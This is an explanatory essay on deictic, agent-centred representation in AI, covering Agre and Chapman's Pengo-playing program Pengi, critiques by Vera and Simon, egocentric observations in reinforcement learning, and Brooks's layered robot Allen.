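# Deictic representation in situated AI: from Pengi and behaviour-based robots to egocentric reinforcement learning

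## What does it mean to represent a thing by its relation to oneself?

A deictic representation picks out a thing by its relation to an agent and its role in what the agent is doing. An agent here is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, program, animal or person. For example, "the cup I am drinking from" doesn't name the cup or give its position on a map, and it refers to a different cup whenever the drinker changes cups. "Deictic" is a linguistic term for expressions that point, and *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (Finney, Gardiol and Oates, 2013) credits Philip Agre and David Chapman with bringing it into artificial intelligence.

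In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) described a program that plays a video game in which a penguin fights off bees, and offered it as proof that "complex, apparently planful activity" can do without explicit models of the world. Rodney Brooks, who worked with them at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, was building mobile robots on similar principles. Many programs that learn by trial and error now receive observations centred on themselves. The designers of all these systems leave out some or all of the explicit description of the world, with the program itself as one of the things in it, that AI programs once started from. This makes the machinery simpler but the goals harder to locate. A program can chase bees without containing any statement that it should, so nobody can look up what it will chase in a different setting.

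### Plans and named objects

Pengi was an argument against the prevailing account of action. Chapman recalls in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that until about 1985, researchers in AI and cognitive science took it for granted that activity comes from making plans and executing them. Agre's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988), traces this assumption to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), in which Miller, Galanter and Pribram considered a plan essentially the same as a computer program. Agre calls it the "planning view", which holds that any order in an agent's behaviour comes from the agent building a symbolic representation of that behaviour and then following it.

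A program on this pattern kept a world model, an internal structure it used to look up or predict the state of its surroundings. In researchers' favourite toy domain, a table with blocks on it, the model was a list of statements about named individuals, such as ON(C,A) for "block C is on block A". Given the goal ON(A,B), a planner searched for a sequence of actions that would achieve it, working out what had to be true before each action and what would be true afterwards. In this example, the plan is to move C to the table and then perform PUT-ON(A,B). A second component, the executive, carried out the steps in order and returned control to the planner if one failed.

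In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) summarise the division of labour between planner and executive as "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb", and they raise four objections to it. First, Chapman had proved that constructing plans becomes computationally intractable as the descriptions of actions grow more realistic. Second, other agents and processes change the world while the executive is carrying out the plan. Third, a dumb executive needs every detail in advance, and nobody can supply every detail of a real task. Finally, before the executive can perform PUT-ON(A,B), it has to find out which objects in front of it are A and B.

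An agent that names individual objects has to tell them apart. Agre and Chapman remark that this would be easy if every object had a bar code, but suitcases at an airport and cars in a car park have no such labels, and distinguishing them takes work. Agre thought this difficulty had stayed hidden because researchers tested their programs in simulated worlds, where the simulator and the planner shared the same symbols, so the planner never had to work out which block was BLOCK-A. In his example, a flatmate finishes a box of corn flakes at night and opens a new one. An agent that names its objects then has to work out that this morning's box is CFB-137 and last night's was CFB-136, even though the distinction makes no difference to breakfast.

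This view still allows that people use plans. Agre and Chapman gave three people who did not know the area one sentence of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway, about three blocks away, and all three got there. The directions ended "take the first right and it'll be on your left". Which street is the first right depends on where the walker is and which way they are facing, so the sentence works only for someone already on the route who can look around. A plan of this sort is one resource among others for deciding what to do next. Three walkers prove little about cognition, but the case shows how a usable plan can leave people to identify objects when they carry it out.

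### Objective and deictic representation

An objective representation gives each individual a name or coordinates, such as CFB-137 or a grid reference, that stay the same regardless of who is looking or why. "Objective" here is unrelated to accuracy. Agre asked only whether dividing the world into such individuals helps an agent that has to act, and took no position on whether the world really consists of them.

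A deictic representation is both indexical and functional. It is indexical because its reference depends on who uses it, where and when. The standard examples are words such as "I", which, as Perry (1997) explains in *Indexicals and Demonstratives*, designates whoever utters it. A deictic representation is also functional, in Agre's sense, because it picks out a thing by the role that thing plays in what the agent is doing. In Agre and Chapman's example from Pengi, the-bee-I-am-chasing, the "I" makes the representation indexical and the "chasing" makes it functional. Unlike a name such as BEE-34, which always refers to the same bee, the-bee-I-am-chasing can refer to one bee now and another a minute later.

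A representation can have one of these two properties without the other. "The cup to my left" is indexical, since which cup it refers to depends on where the speaker is sitting, but it doesn't specify whether the speaker is drinking from the cup, washing it or ignoring it. "The cup robot 4 is drinking from" specifies the cup's role in an activity, but it refers to the same cup whoever says it, because it names the drinker. Only a representation with both properties is fully deictic.

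Agre's scheme has two kinds of element, entities and aspects. An entity is a role that a thing in the world can fill for the agent, such as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from. An aspect is a condition of an entity that the agent registers, such as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty. Agre says these names are "only theorist's conveniences, not symbols in agents' heads", so the agent does not store English phrases and read them. The hyphens mark that the words within a name have no separate function. Nothing in the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty connects it with the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-within-reach, although an English reader can see that both concern the same cup.

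For Agre, the agent is connected to the cup by a causal relationship that it maintains through its actions, rather than by a symbol. He kept three identical green mugs in his office. The one he was drinking from stood on a coaster a little to his left, and he looked at it as he reached for it and put it back in the same place. Those habits made that mug the-cup-I-am-drinking-from. Sometimes the relationship is harder to maintain, as in a bar after somebody has bought another round and each drinker has to keep track of whose glass is whose. An aspect also has to be operational, so some part of the agent must change when, for example, the cup runs dry.

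Because entities are defined partly by function, one object can be two entities, and an agent may not apply what it knows about one to the other. Agre was reading a newspaper outdoors when a breeze lifted it, so he set his coffee mug on the pages. A little later he picked up the mug to drink, and the paper blew away. The mug was both paperweight and cup, but he did not apply what he knew about the paperweight to the cup. A friend of his used the office water cooler both to drink and to wet a dry nose. After the cooler was moved, the friend immediately went to the new spot when he was thirsty, but for a couple of weeks he kept walking to the old one to wet his nose. These anecdotes fit an agent that organizes its knowledge by role better than one that stores everything about an object under the object's name, though someone who believes in named objects could attribute both to absent-mindedness.

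### The same episode written both ways

Suppose that on Monday an agent learns to refill its cup when the cup is empty, and on Tuesday it has a different cup. In the notation of a mid-1980s planner and in Agre's scheme, the two days look like this:

| | Objective | Deictic |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | DRINKING-FROM(AGENT, CUP-37), EMPTY(CUP-37) | the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty |
| What the agent learns | For every x: if DRINKING-FROM(AGENT, x) and EMPTY(x), then REFILL(x) | When the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty, refill it |
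| Tuesday | DRINKING-FROM(AGENT, CUP-38), EMPTY(CUP-38); set x = CUP-38 | the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty |

To apply Monday's lesson to Tuesday's cup, an agent using the objective version first replaces the constant CUP-37 with a variable, x, and then replaces x with a new constant. The deictic version doesn't refer to a particular cup, so it applies on Tuesday unchanged. Agre says that knowledge in this form transfers "passively". Finney and colleagues similarly point out that an agent that has learned what to do with the cup it is holding does not need to identify it as cup3 or cup7.

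The objective rule, which refers to objects by name, also works and covers the same cases, but Agre objected to what the agent must do before the rule can fire. It has to enter CUP-38 in its database, decide whether this is CUP-37 again, and match the rule against the cups it has listed. Agre also wanted to build agents out of networks with fixed connections, modelled on nerve cells, and such a network has no efficient way to attach any value to any variable. One remedy is a separate node for each possible pairing, but 5 variables and 1,000 nameable objects then need 5,000 nodes, and each new object adds five more. An entity such as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from needs the same small piece of circuitry however many cups there are in the world.

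In a sense, an entity is a variable whose value is set by the agent's situation. Work following *Pengi* has described it this way. *Representing Inferences and their Lexicalization* (2021) describes a language-understanding system with "indexical functional variables" and cites Agre's three office cups as the model. Unlike x in the table, an entity does not require any part of the agent to hold a name for its value.

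Deictic representation does not track the identity of individual objects. Chapman and Agre had already pointed this out in a 1986 paper, *Abstract Reasoning as Emergent from Concrete Activity*. A conventional program that meets bowl-259 a second time can recognise it as bowl-259. With their representations, "things that look the same are the same", and the agent can only see whether a bowl is there. In his thesis, Agre readily accepts this limitation, arguing that an agent seldom needs to know which of two indistinguishable cups it has. He allowed that agents might also use other forms of representation, such as language, where identity matters. The scheme also does not tell a designer which entities to represent. The choice between the-cup-I-am-drinking-from and the-container-I-am-ingesting-from, for example, depends on the activity, and Agre and Chapman made such choices by hand for Pengi.

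Agre and Chapman's terminology changed as they worked. The 1986 paper uses "indexical-functional representations". In September 1988 they were writing "indexical-functional, or deictic", and by Agre's thesis, submitted that October, "deictic representation" had become the standard term. Others took up the idea as "indexical-functional aspects". *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* uses this phrase and reports that Pattie Maes proposed such aspects as a substitute for variables in her own action-selection networks. The phrase also heads the relevant part of Spector's lecture notes in *Situated Activity*, which contrasts `(at block-213 427 991)` with `the-block-I'm-pushing`.

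Agre says that Heidegger's account of everyday dealings with equipment in *Being and Time* directly influenced his notion of deictic representation. He finds ideas similar to passive transfer in John Perry's and Gareth Evans's work on indexicals. He also considers his scheme closely related to the psychologist James Gibson's affordances, the features of things that lend themselves to an action, as a handle does to grasping.

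### Egocentric observations and learned policies

Most agents that now take an agent-centred view of the world learn their behaviour. An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Engineers can write the policy by hand or use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, usually calculated as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

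Finney and colleagues supply a concrete case. Their program had to pick up a green block in a simulated blocks world, after clearing away any blocks on top of it. It received a reward for success, a penalty for an action that failed, such as trying to pick up the table, and a smaller penalty for every other step. They started from a common method called Q-learning, in which the program keeps an estimate Q(o,a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a on observation o. After each step it corrects the estimate:

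Q(o,a) ← Q(o,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′,a′) − Q(o,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, o′ is the next observation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for lifting a red block off the green one is 0, the step gives a reward of −1, and the best next action has an estimate of 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the new estimate is 0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 9 − 0) = 4, so the program becomes more likely to clear the green block next time. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a probability of 0.10 it explores by acting at random. Training uses the reward to adjust the estimates, but the finished policy maps observations to actions and need not contain any statement of what the reward was for.

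In an allocentric observation, the world has a fixed frame and the agent moves within it, like a dot on a street map. In an egocentric observation, the agent's position is fixed and the world shifts around it, as in the view through a windscreen. According to Geib, Rye and Sarathy in *Portals and Spaces*, almost all AI work on planning and on recognising other agents' plans has assumed universal coordinates, which are allocentric.

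On a game board, allocentric positions can be converted to egocentric ones by subtraction. If a penguin is at column 3, row 7 and a bee is at column 5, row 7, the bee's egocentric position is its own coordinates minus the penguin's, which gives (2, 0), or two squares to the right. When the penguin steps right, only its own entry changes in an allocentric observation, to (4, 7). In the egocentric observation, the penguin stays at (0, 0), the bee's position becomes (1, 0) and the position of every ice cube shifts one square left. If the penguin and everything around it were moved ten columns over, every allocentric column number would change but the egocentric positions would stay the same. A policy that has learned to deal with a bee two squares to the right can therefore deal with it anywhere on the board. This is Agre's passive transfer again, with places instead of cups. It has the corresponding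 drawback that the agent can't tell from egocentric positions alone which part of the board the penguin is in.

An egocentric image is therefore indexical, because it is centred on the agent, but not functional, because it carries no information about the agent's purposes. An image with one bee at (2, 0) and another at (−3, 1) is the same whether the penguin is chasing the first bee, running from the second or heading for an ice cube. The representation the-bee-I-am-chasing would single out one of the two. Agre and Chapman built such roles into Pengi by hand. A learning program that starts from an egocentric image is given only the image and the reward, so any distinction it makes between a bee to chase and a bee to flee comes from training.

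## How does Pengi play its game without naming a single bee?

Pengi has six pointers, which it places on the few objects that matter at the moment, and a fixed circuit that turns simple facts about those objects into joystick movements. It doesn't name individual bees or keep a list of them.

### The rules of Pengo

Pengo was an arcade game of the early 1980s. In *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, Chapman told the podcaster Marick that he had recreated it from memory, rather inaccurately and without some of its complications. The player uses a joystick and a button to control a cartoon penguin on a board with bees and a maze of ice cubes. The penguin and the bees can all kick the cubes. A kicked cube slides in a straight line until it hits something. It kills any creature it hits, but if it hits another cube, it stops and the other cube doesn't move.

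The penguin can die from the sting of a bee that gets too close or from an ice cube that a bee has kicked. It can kill a bee only by kicking an ice cube into it, and the player wins by killing all the bees. The bees fly at a constant speed, generally towards the penguin, and change direction at random every few seconds. A bee that happens to be in position to kick a cube at the penguin does so, but bees never manoeuvre to get into position.

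By Chapman's count, one scene from a game contained about 250 objects, and the creatures moved about twenty times a second. A conventional program would give each object that mattered a name, such as BEE-34 or ICE-CUBE-61, and would have to keep its list up to date at that pace. Its plans would also keep failing, because while the penguin is walking round behind a cube, the target may fly off, another bee may arrive, or a kick may send the cube somewhere else. Agre adds that reacting to events isn't enough either, because a player without a goal, such as getting behind a particular cube, only deals with one emergency after another.

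### A circuit without memory

Pengi's two main parts are a visual system that extracts facts from the screen and a central system that chooses the moves. The motor side is trivial, with three wires carrying the joystick position and button state to the game.

The central system is a combinational circuit of several hundred logic gates, which means its outputs depend only on its present inputs. It has no flip-flops, the standard circuits for storing a bit, and it runs no program. On every clock tick, the gates turn results from the visual system into commands. Some commands move the penguin, and the others set what the visual system will examine next.

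A circuit without memory has trouble interpreting the answers it receives. Suppose that on one tick it uses a distance test to check whether a bee is near an ice cube. The answer comes back on the next tick as a single bit. But the circuit also uses this test to compare the penguin with a cube, and it has nowhere to record which comparison it made. Agre and Chapman solved this with delay lines, which hold each result from the visual system for one extra tick, so the circuit receives the previous tick's results alongside the current ones. Since the previous results determined which comparison the circuit made, they also determine what the answer means. An earlier version of Pengi used latches, another kind of one-bit memory, but Agre and Chapman preferred delay lines because they wanted the least machinery that would work.

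Only Pengi's central system works without state. The visual system has memory, so Pengi as a whole retains information for more than one tick. Chapman stressed this when a critic, Matthew Ginsberg, treated Pengi as a giant lookup table from sensor readings to actions, which would need an impossible number of entries. Pengi can act differently on two occasions when the screen looks identical, because its pointers may be on different objects. Chapman also cited John Tsotsos's result that a visual system without memory, and without limits on what might appear in the image, needs circuitry that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A small amount of memory can reduce this to linear growth.

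### Markers and operators

Agre and Chapman call the pointers markers. A marker indicates a place on the screen and follows any moving object it is on. Once a marker is on a bee, the circuit can keep testing whatever is under that marker without storing the bee's position or appearance.

The idea comes from the vision researcher Shimon Ullman, who proposed in 1984 that people answer many questions about a scene with visual routines, sequences of a few basic operations. To decide whether a dot lies inside a closed curve, for example, a routine can spread "colour" outwards from the dot, stopping at any line, and then check a point that is certain to be outside the curve. If the colour has reached that point, the dot is outside the curve. Ullman thought of a routine as something like a stored computer program. Agre and Chapman saw it as only a recurring pattern in the exchanges between the two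 parts of Pengi, with the central system choosing afresh on each tick which operations to use. They also let markers follow moving objects, which Ullman's could not.

Pengi's visual system has about twenty operators, the exact number depending on how one counts duplicates. In Agre's notation, an exclamation mark shows that an operator moves a marker, and a question mark shows that it runs a test. The most important ones are:

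| Operator | What it does |
|---|---|
| `index-thing!` | Puts a marker on a penguin, bee or ice cube, whichever kind the circuit specifies |
| `index-moving-thing-near!` | Puts a marker on a moving object near another marker |
| `warp-marker!` | Moves one marker to where another is, so that both follow the same object |
| `warp-freespace!` | Crosses empty space in a given direction and puts a marker on the first object it reaches |
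| `marks-bee?` | Tests whether the object under a marker is a bee |
| `towards?` | Tests whether one marker is moving towards another |
| `nearer?` | Compares the distances from one marker to two others |
| `aligned?` | Tests whether two markers are in line, horizontally or vertically |
| `freespace-between?` | Tests whether there is only empty space between two marked objects |
| `adjacent?` | Tests whether two marked objects are next to each other |

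The circuit specifies a marker by its number, which takes three wires, and most answers are a single bit. Distances are coarse. The visual system allows for several ranges, but Pengi uses only one, about a quarter of the board's width.

As the table shows, Pengi represents the kind "bee" but has no names for individual bees. Representing even the kind was awkward for Agre and Chapman, who wanted operators that would also be useful outside the game, for example in cooking or driving. Agre's defence is that bees, penguins and cubes have different colours, shapes and movements in the arcade game, which a general-purpose visual system could detect. He says he and Chapman could just as easily have assigned each type a colour and built an operator that picks out colours.

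The circuit often needs one operator for several purposes at once. For example, it may need to know whether the bee is near an obstacle and whether the penguin is near the cube it is about to kick. Agre describes the solution as an argument, in which one part of the circuit proposes an action and others may object. In hardware, logic gates let an action go ahead if its proposal wire is on and no objection wire is on. On the first tick of a game, one circuit proposes using `index-thing!` to find the penguin and another proposes using it to find a bee. The first proposal also serves as an objection to the second, so Pengi finds the penguin first.

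Where the priorities became too complicated, Agre and Chapman duplicated the operator. Pengi has two copies each of `nearer?`, `aligned?` and `warp-marker!`. It also constantly runs separate copies of an operator that gives the direction from one marker to another, for about half a dozen pairs of markers. Agre admits that they duplicated `warp-marker!` because they "didn't have the patience" to work out how its two uses could share it. He found these conflicts the hardest part of writing Pengi, which encouraged him because keeping track of everything is also the hardest part of playing Pengo. But the duplicates weaken the comparison with people, and he concedes that Pengi can probably judge more spatial relations at once than a person can.

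### One attack, step by step

In Agre's main example, the penguin is below and to the left of an ice cube, and a bee is in the same row as the cube, to the right of it. Pengi uses four of its markers to kill the bee.

Pengi puts marker 0 on the penguin on the first tick and leaves it there for the rest of the game. The circuit for this action has one condition, that marker 0 is not already on a penguin, so it turns off once the marker is in place. Pengi's tests can then relate other objects to the penguin, although whether this makes the penguin Pengi's "I" is a separate question.

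Pengi keeps marker 1 on what Agre calls the-current-bee, the bee it is attacking or running away from, and uses marker 2 to look for a better candidate. On every other tick, `index-moving-thing-near!` puts marker 2 on something moving near the penguin, and the ticks in between leave time to test that object. If it is a bee and is nearer to the penguin than the current bee, `warp-marker!` moves marker 1 onto it. Pengi then drops whatever it was doing about the old bee and deals with the new one. In Agre's general description, marker 1 should be on the most "interesting" bee, and a dangerous attacker is more interesting than a vulnerable bee in flight. In the simplified code he prints, however, interesting just means near, and he notes that one could add many more conditions.

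Marker 3 searches for something to kick. It goes from one nearby ice cube to another until it lands on one that passes three tests:

usable = free path to bee AND NOT cube moving AND NOT (bee closer to cube than penguin is AND bee heading for cube)

The first test checks that nothing will stop the cube on its way to the bee. The second rules out cubes that a creature has already kicked. The third guards against a bee that could get to the cube first and kick it at the penguin.

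Once marker 3 is on a usable cube, three small circuits control the penguin. If the penguin is not in line with the cube, one circuit proposes moving into line. If it is in line, another proposes moving towards the cube. If it is next to the cube, the third proposes a kick. To see how they work together, imagine a simplified board with the penguin at column 2, row 3, the cube at column 4, row 5, and the bee at column 8, row 5, with rows counted upwards. The circuit never handles these coordinates. It receives only directions and the answers to the tests:

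| Penguin's position | In line with cube? | Next to cube? | Free path from cube to bee? | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | no | no | yes | up |
| (2, 4) | no | no | yes | up |
| (2, 5) | yes | no | yes | right |
| (3, 5) | yes | yes | yes | kick |

The moves happen in order because each one changes the answers so that the condition for the next becomes true. The path must stay free throughout, so if the bee flies up two rows while the penguin is on its way, the attack ends without a kick. Pengi also keeps searching with marker 2 during the attack. If it finds a more urgent bee, it may deal with that one first and then return to the half-finished attack if that is still the best option.

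Markers give Pengi some inertia, because while they are on a particular bee and cube, most of the tests concern those objects. When a lot is happening at once, the circuit may not get a chance to move marker 2 to other bees, and one of them can come up behind the penguin and sting it. Agre says he often loses in the same way.

An attack on BEE-34 and a later attack on BEE-35 use the same markers, wires and gates, so the circuit doesn't need to tell the two bees apart. Pengi also has no component called the-bee-I-am-attacking. A bee fills that role because marker 1 follows it while the attack circuits steer the penguin around it. A bee can change roles without looking any different. When the penguin, a cube and a bee are in line, whichever creature is closer to the cube can kick it at the other, so Pengi attacks if the penguin is closer and has to move the penguin out of the way if the bee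 is.

This scheme can't single out a bee for long. Agre considers a case where Pengi has to remember which bee is especially dangerous. He replies that people can't do this easily either, and suggests that doubters try to keep track of one monster while playing a video game. People usually keep track of one object among similar ones by marking it or keeping it in a special place. This reasonably explains why Pengo players don't need names, but if bees looked alike and differed in danger, Pengi still couldn't tell them apart once its marker moved elsewhere.

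### The two-ice-cube trick

When no ice cube is in line with the bee, Pengi can wait for the bee to move or line up a cube itself. Suppose two cubes are some distance apart in a row, and the bee is in line with the empty square just in front of the second cube. Pengi kicks the first cube towards the second, and it slides until it hits the second cube and stops in line with the bee. Pengi then goes round behind the first cube and kicks it at the bee. Agre calls this Pengi's best trick and says nobody can win without doing it regularly.

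Pengi arrives at these two kicks by inspecting the screen, although from the outside they look like a two-step plan. A planner could produce the same kicks, but it would start from a stored description of the board, calculate where the first cube would stop and conclude that a second kick would then kill the bee. Pengi's visual operators check that the paths are clear and that the second cube is in the right place to stop the first. After the first kick, a marker follows the sliding cube. `warp-freespace!` runs ahead from that marker in the direction of travel and drops another marker on the first object it reaches, which is the cube that will stop the sliding one. Agre calls this technique visualization. It predicts one event by examining the space where the event will happen, so it would fail if that part of the board were out of sight.

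A planner's executive makes the second kick because its program counter, a number that records which step of the plan comes next, has reached 2. Pengi makes the second kick because the cube, the bee and the penguin are in the right positions and the path is clear. It would do the same if the cube had been there since the start of the game. If the bee flies away after the first kick, the conditions for the second don't arise, and Pengi has no plan to abandon or repair.

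Planner designers knew about this problem and partly remedied it by having the executive check before each step that its preconditions still held. Agre objects that these checks can detect that a plan is failing but not that a different plan would now be better. Pengi often breaks off a routine because a better opportunity has come up. Agre also quotes the builders of Shakey, an early mobile robot, who wrote in 1972 that making a whole new plan after every step would eliminate many execution problems but take too much computation. Pengi can reconsider on every tick because it consults a fixed circuit instead of searching for a plan.

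Agre compares this with difference reduction, a method Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described in 1960. Their program compared its current state with its goal, chose an operation that would reduce one of the differences, and repeated this until none were left. It did this in an internal simulation, whereas Pengi does it on the board. Pengi's first kick lines up a cube with the bee, and its second kills the bee. Agre suggests that somebody could make an omelette this way, by repeatedly looking for something that needs doing and doing it. An obvious drawback is that an agent can't take back a real move as it can a simulated one.

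The comparison with a planner leaves out the work Agre and Chapman did themselves. They foresaw the two-ice-cube trick, worked out why it succeeds and built circuits to recognise the arrangement that calls for the first kick. Given only an accurate description of the game, a planner could in principle discover the trick, or a version with three cubes. Pengi can perform only the routines its designers provided for, though it can interrupt and combine them in ways they did not list.

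### How well Pengi plays, and what its designers simulated

Agre says that Pengi is a little better at the game than he is, winning "from time to time" and usually making a decent contest of it. He calls himself a beginner and Chapman extremely expert, and says that Chapman's play has subtleties that neither of them could put into words. Decades later, Chapman gave Marick a similar assessment. He said that Pengi could track more moving objects than a person can but played much worse than a reasonably competent human, which he attributed to the small number of routines he and Agre had built. They had intended to add more after publishing *Pengi*, but Agre had a doctorate to finish and Chapman wanted to move in a different direction, which led to his later programs Blockhead and Sonja.

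Pengi's performance shows that a circuit without plans or names can attack, retreat and set up two-stage kills in a fast and partly random game. It doesn't show that such a circuit can play well, because Pengi played like a beginner despite tracking better than a human. More routines might have made it play well, as Chapman expected, but he and Agre never built them.

Agre acknowledges that Pengi's simulated visual system "certainly sweeps some important issues under the rug". Ideally, a cable would carry the game's picture to a computer that detected edges, motion and shapes. In the version that he and Chapman built, the visual system instead reads the game's own data and calculates what each operator would have found, so a test such as `marks-bee?` never has to recognise a bee in an image. They also simulated the central circuit, but gate by gate, so Agre thought that less was lost there.

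This matters because Pengi depends heavily on vision. If `freespace-between?` sometimes gave the wrong answer, or a marker slipped from one bee to another as they crossed, the memoryless circuit would have no record with which to correct the mistake. Agre and Chapman tested whether a simple circuit can play Pengo given accurate visual information, and left the problem of obtaining that information to others. They did, however, use only operators that they thought a real visual system could compute, and took some of them from research on human attention.

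Pengi also sees the whole board all the time, as a human player does. It looks at the screen from outside instead of through the penguin's eyes, so its view is allocentric. The markers and circuits are the agent-centred part of the system, as they relate other objects to the penguin. Agre acknowledged that Pengi has a body "only in a limited sense" because nothing is ever behind it.

### Are the markers variables?

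Agre claimed that Pengi can do without variables. Readers often objected that a marker looks like a variable, because it can be on one bee now and another later, much as x can stand for one number and then another. Agre replied that a variable connects a name to its current value, both inside the machine, whereas a marker connects the agent to a thing in the world, through a causal process that keeps the marker on the bee as it flies. He thought that calling this a variable made the word so broad that it was almost useless.

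The causal process does make a difference. If a program stores a bee's position as the value of x, the value goes out of date as soon as the bee moves, and the program has to correct it. A marker moves with the bee, so the central circuit never has to update a value. However, the visual system does the tracking, and Agre's distinction doesn't explain how.

Vera and Simon (1993) pressed this point in *Situated Action*, a detailed defence of symbolic AI. They argued that Pengi's markers must be internal representations, because they aren't physically attached to the bees as sprayed paint would be, and that it isn't enough to say that a pattern of interaction keeps them in place. They also argued that "the bee that is chasing me" is a perfectly good symbol, since a symbol need not refer to a fixed individual. For comparison, they described a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in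 which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The program finds the largest disk not yet on the goal peg. If other disks are in the way, it tries to move the largest of them first. It looks at the pegs again after each move, so it can carry on even if somebody has rearranged the disks. It is an ordinary symbolic program, yet it uses phrases such as "the largest blocking disk", which pick out objects by their role just as Agre's do.

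Vera and Simon's example refutes the idea that only a non-symbolic system can refer to things by role or choose each move from the current scene. It does less damage to Agre's claims about machinery, because Vera and Simon define a symbol so broadly that even a nerve impulse counts if it stands for something. Pengi's markers and wires fit that definition, but so would the parts of almost any device that responds to its surroundings. Calling Pengi symbolic in this sense therefore doesn't settle whether it needs the pattern matching and growing lists of names that Agre wanted to avoid.

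Agre's collaborators described markers in terms closer to his critics'. Chapman calls them "pointers into the retinal image", and a pointer is a standard programming device for indirect reference. Agre and Horswill (1997) wrote in *Lifeworld Analysis* that a person's gaze "implements a binding". Binding usually means giving a variable its value. A person can bind "this egg" by looking at an egg, as long as they don't look away. In *Grounding Mundane Inference in Perception*, Horswill (1998) presents deictic representation as a scheme in which the perceptual system, rather than the reasoning system, binds variables. He built a robot that fetches coloured balls using a small, fixed set of roles, such as DESTINATION for where the ball should go. He says one can regard these roles either as bound variables or as names whose reference depends on the situation.

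Pengi's code supports Horswill's description. The command that moves marker 1 to where marker 2 is has the same effect as the assignment "let x equal y". Marker 3 tries one cube after another until it finds one that passes the tests, as a conventional program might try different values of x in a rule. Pengi therefore effectively has variables. Agre's reply does not refute this, but it is right that Pengi needs less machinery. Pengi has six markers however many objects are on the board, the visual system keeps them up to date, and the central circuit handles only marker numbers and simple test results. A program with a name for every bee and cube needs far more machinery, and Agre and Chapman set out to demonstrate this difference.

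### Is the image a world model?

Other readers asked whether Pengi really lacked a world model, since the picture of the board could serve as one and visualizing a cube's path could count as simulation. Agre concedes that the line between running a visual routine and running a simulation is less sharp than it appears. But he maintains that a retinal image is a poor world model because it contains only intensities of light, so it doesn't specify which objects are present or how they are related. Its relation to the outside world also depends on where the agent is and which way it is facing, whereas an objective model would stay the same if the agent turned round.

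Both reasons apply better to a robot with a camera than to Pengi. Pengi's visual system gets the kinds and positions of objects from the game's data, not from light intensities. Agre also admits that Pengi's location and orientation are always the same. The game redraws the screen at every step, which gives Pengi a complete and exact map of the board. A planner could use such a map, and the design of most planners of the time assumed that something would supply one.

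Agre's reply still holds for what Pengi does with the map. On each tick, Pengi tests a few relations among a few marked objects and uses the answers. It doesn't copy the map into a list of facts or try out sequences of moves on the copy. As Agre puts it, "Why maintain a model when you can look and see?" Looking is always possible in Pengo, but an agent that sees only part of its surroundings needs another way to deal with a bee behind its back. Pengi provides no evidence about how well such an agent could do that without a model.

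## How do Brooks's robots pursue goals that nothing in them states?

Brooks built each robot's control system from small modules that respond to its sensors, and he arranged them so that their responses together carry out a task. Unlike Pengi, which had a complete and exact view of the board, these robots had to move around ordinary offices and laboratories, where their sensors covered only part of the surroundings and often gave wrong readings.

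Earlier mobile robots such as Shakey built a world model from sensor data, planned a route in the model and then carried out the plan. Brooks, in *New Approaches to Robotics*, says that one pass through this cycle could often take one to five minutes or more. Shakey worked only because its designers had prepared its rooms, which were bare except for large painted blocks and wedges and had dark baseboards that made the edges of the floor easy to see. Brooks wanted robots that worked at human speed in unprepared rooms with people walking through.

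### Allen: avoid, wander, explore

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides a robot's control system by behaviour, a design Brooks called the subsumption architecture. He built a complete robot that could avoid obstacles, tested it, and then added a layer for the next behaviour without changing the one underneath. Other designers divided the control system into sensing, modelling, planning and acting, so their robots couldn't do anything until every part worked. Brooks planned eight levels, ending with reasoning about how objects behave. By 1986 he had built two and part of a third.

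The robot, Allen, was about 17 inches across and had a ring of twelve sonars, which measured distance by timing echoes. Its modules were simple machines with a few possible states, and each changed state when a message arrived or a timer ran out. Modules sent messages over fixed wires. Each new message overwrote the previous one, so messages often got lost.

A higher layer overrides a lower one through extra wires. In inhibition, a signal on the extra wire blocks a module's output for a set time. In suppression, the signal blocks a module's usual input and takes its place. The layers fit together like this:

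| Layer | What it senses | What it sends | What it overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Distances to nearby objects | Commands to move away, and a halt signal if something is straight ahead | Nothing |
| Wander | The avoid layer's estimate of where obstacles are pressing | A random heading every ten seconds or so, adjusted for obstacles | The avoid layer's commands to move away |
| Explore | Free space in the distance, the wheels' movements, and whether the robot is idle | Headings towards a distant spot | The wander layer's random headings |

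The avoid layer records obstacles by their direction and distance from the robot, so its picture of the room is egocentric. It treats each obstacle as if it pushed the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance:

F = −Σ uᵢ / dᵢ²

Here dᵢ is the distance to obstacle i, and uᵢ is an arrow of length 1 pointing towards it. Suppose one obstacle is 1 metre ahead and another is 2 metres left. The one ahead pushes the robot backwards with a force of 1, and the one on the left pushes it to the right with a force of 1/4. If the total force is above a threshold, the robot turns in the direction of that force and moves. A separate module sends the halt signal whenever something is directly ahead, even if the robot is already standing still.

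The wander layer adds its random heading to this sum as a pull. If the pull has a strength of 2 and points straight ahead, the total is 1 forwards and 1/4 to the right, so the robot advances while veering away from the obstacle on its left. The obstacle ahead pushes harder as the robot approaches, and at about 0.7 metres its push cancels the pull. The resulting command replaces the avoid layer's command to move away, but the avoid layer still calculates the forces and can halt the robot.

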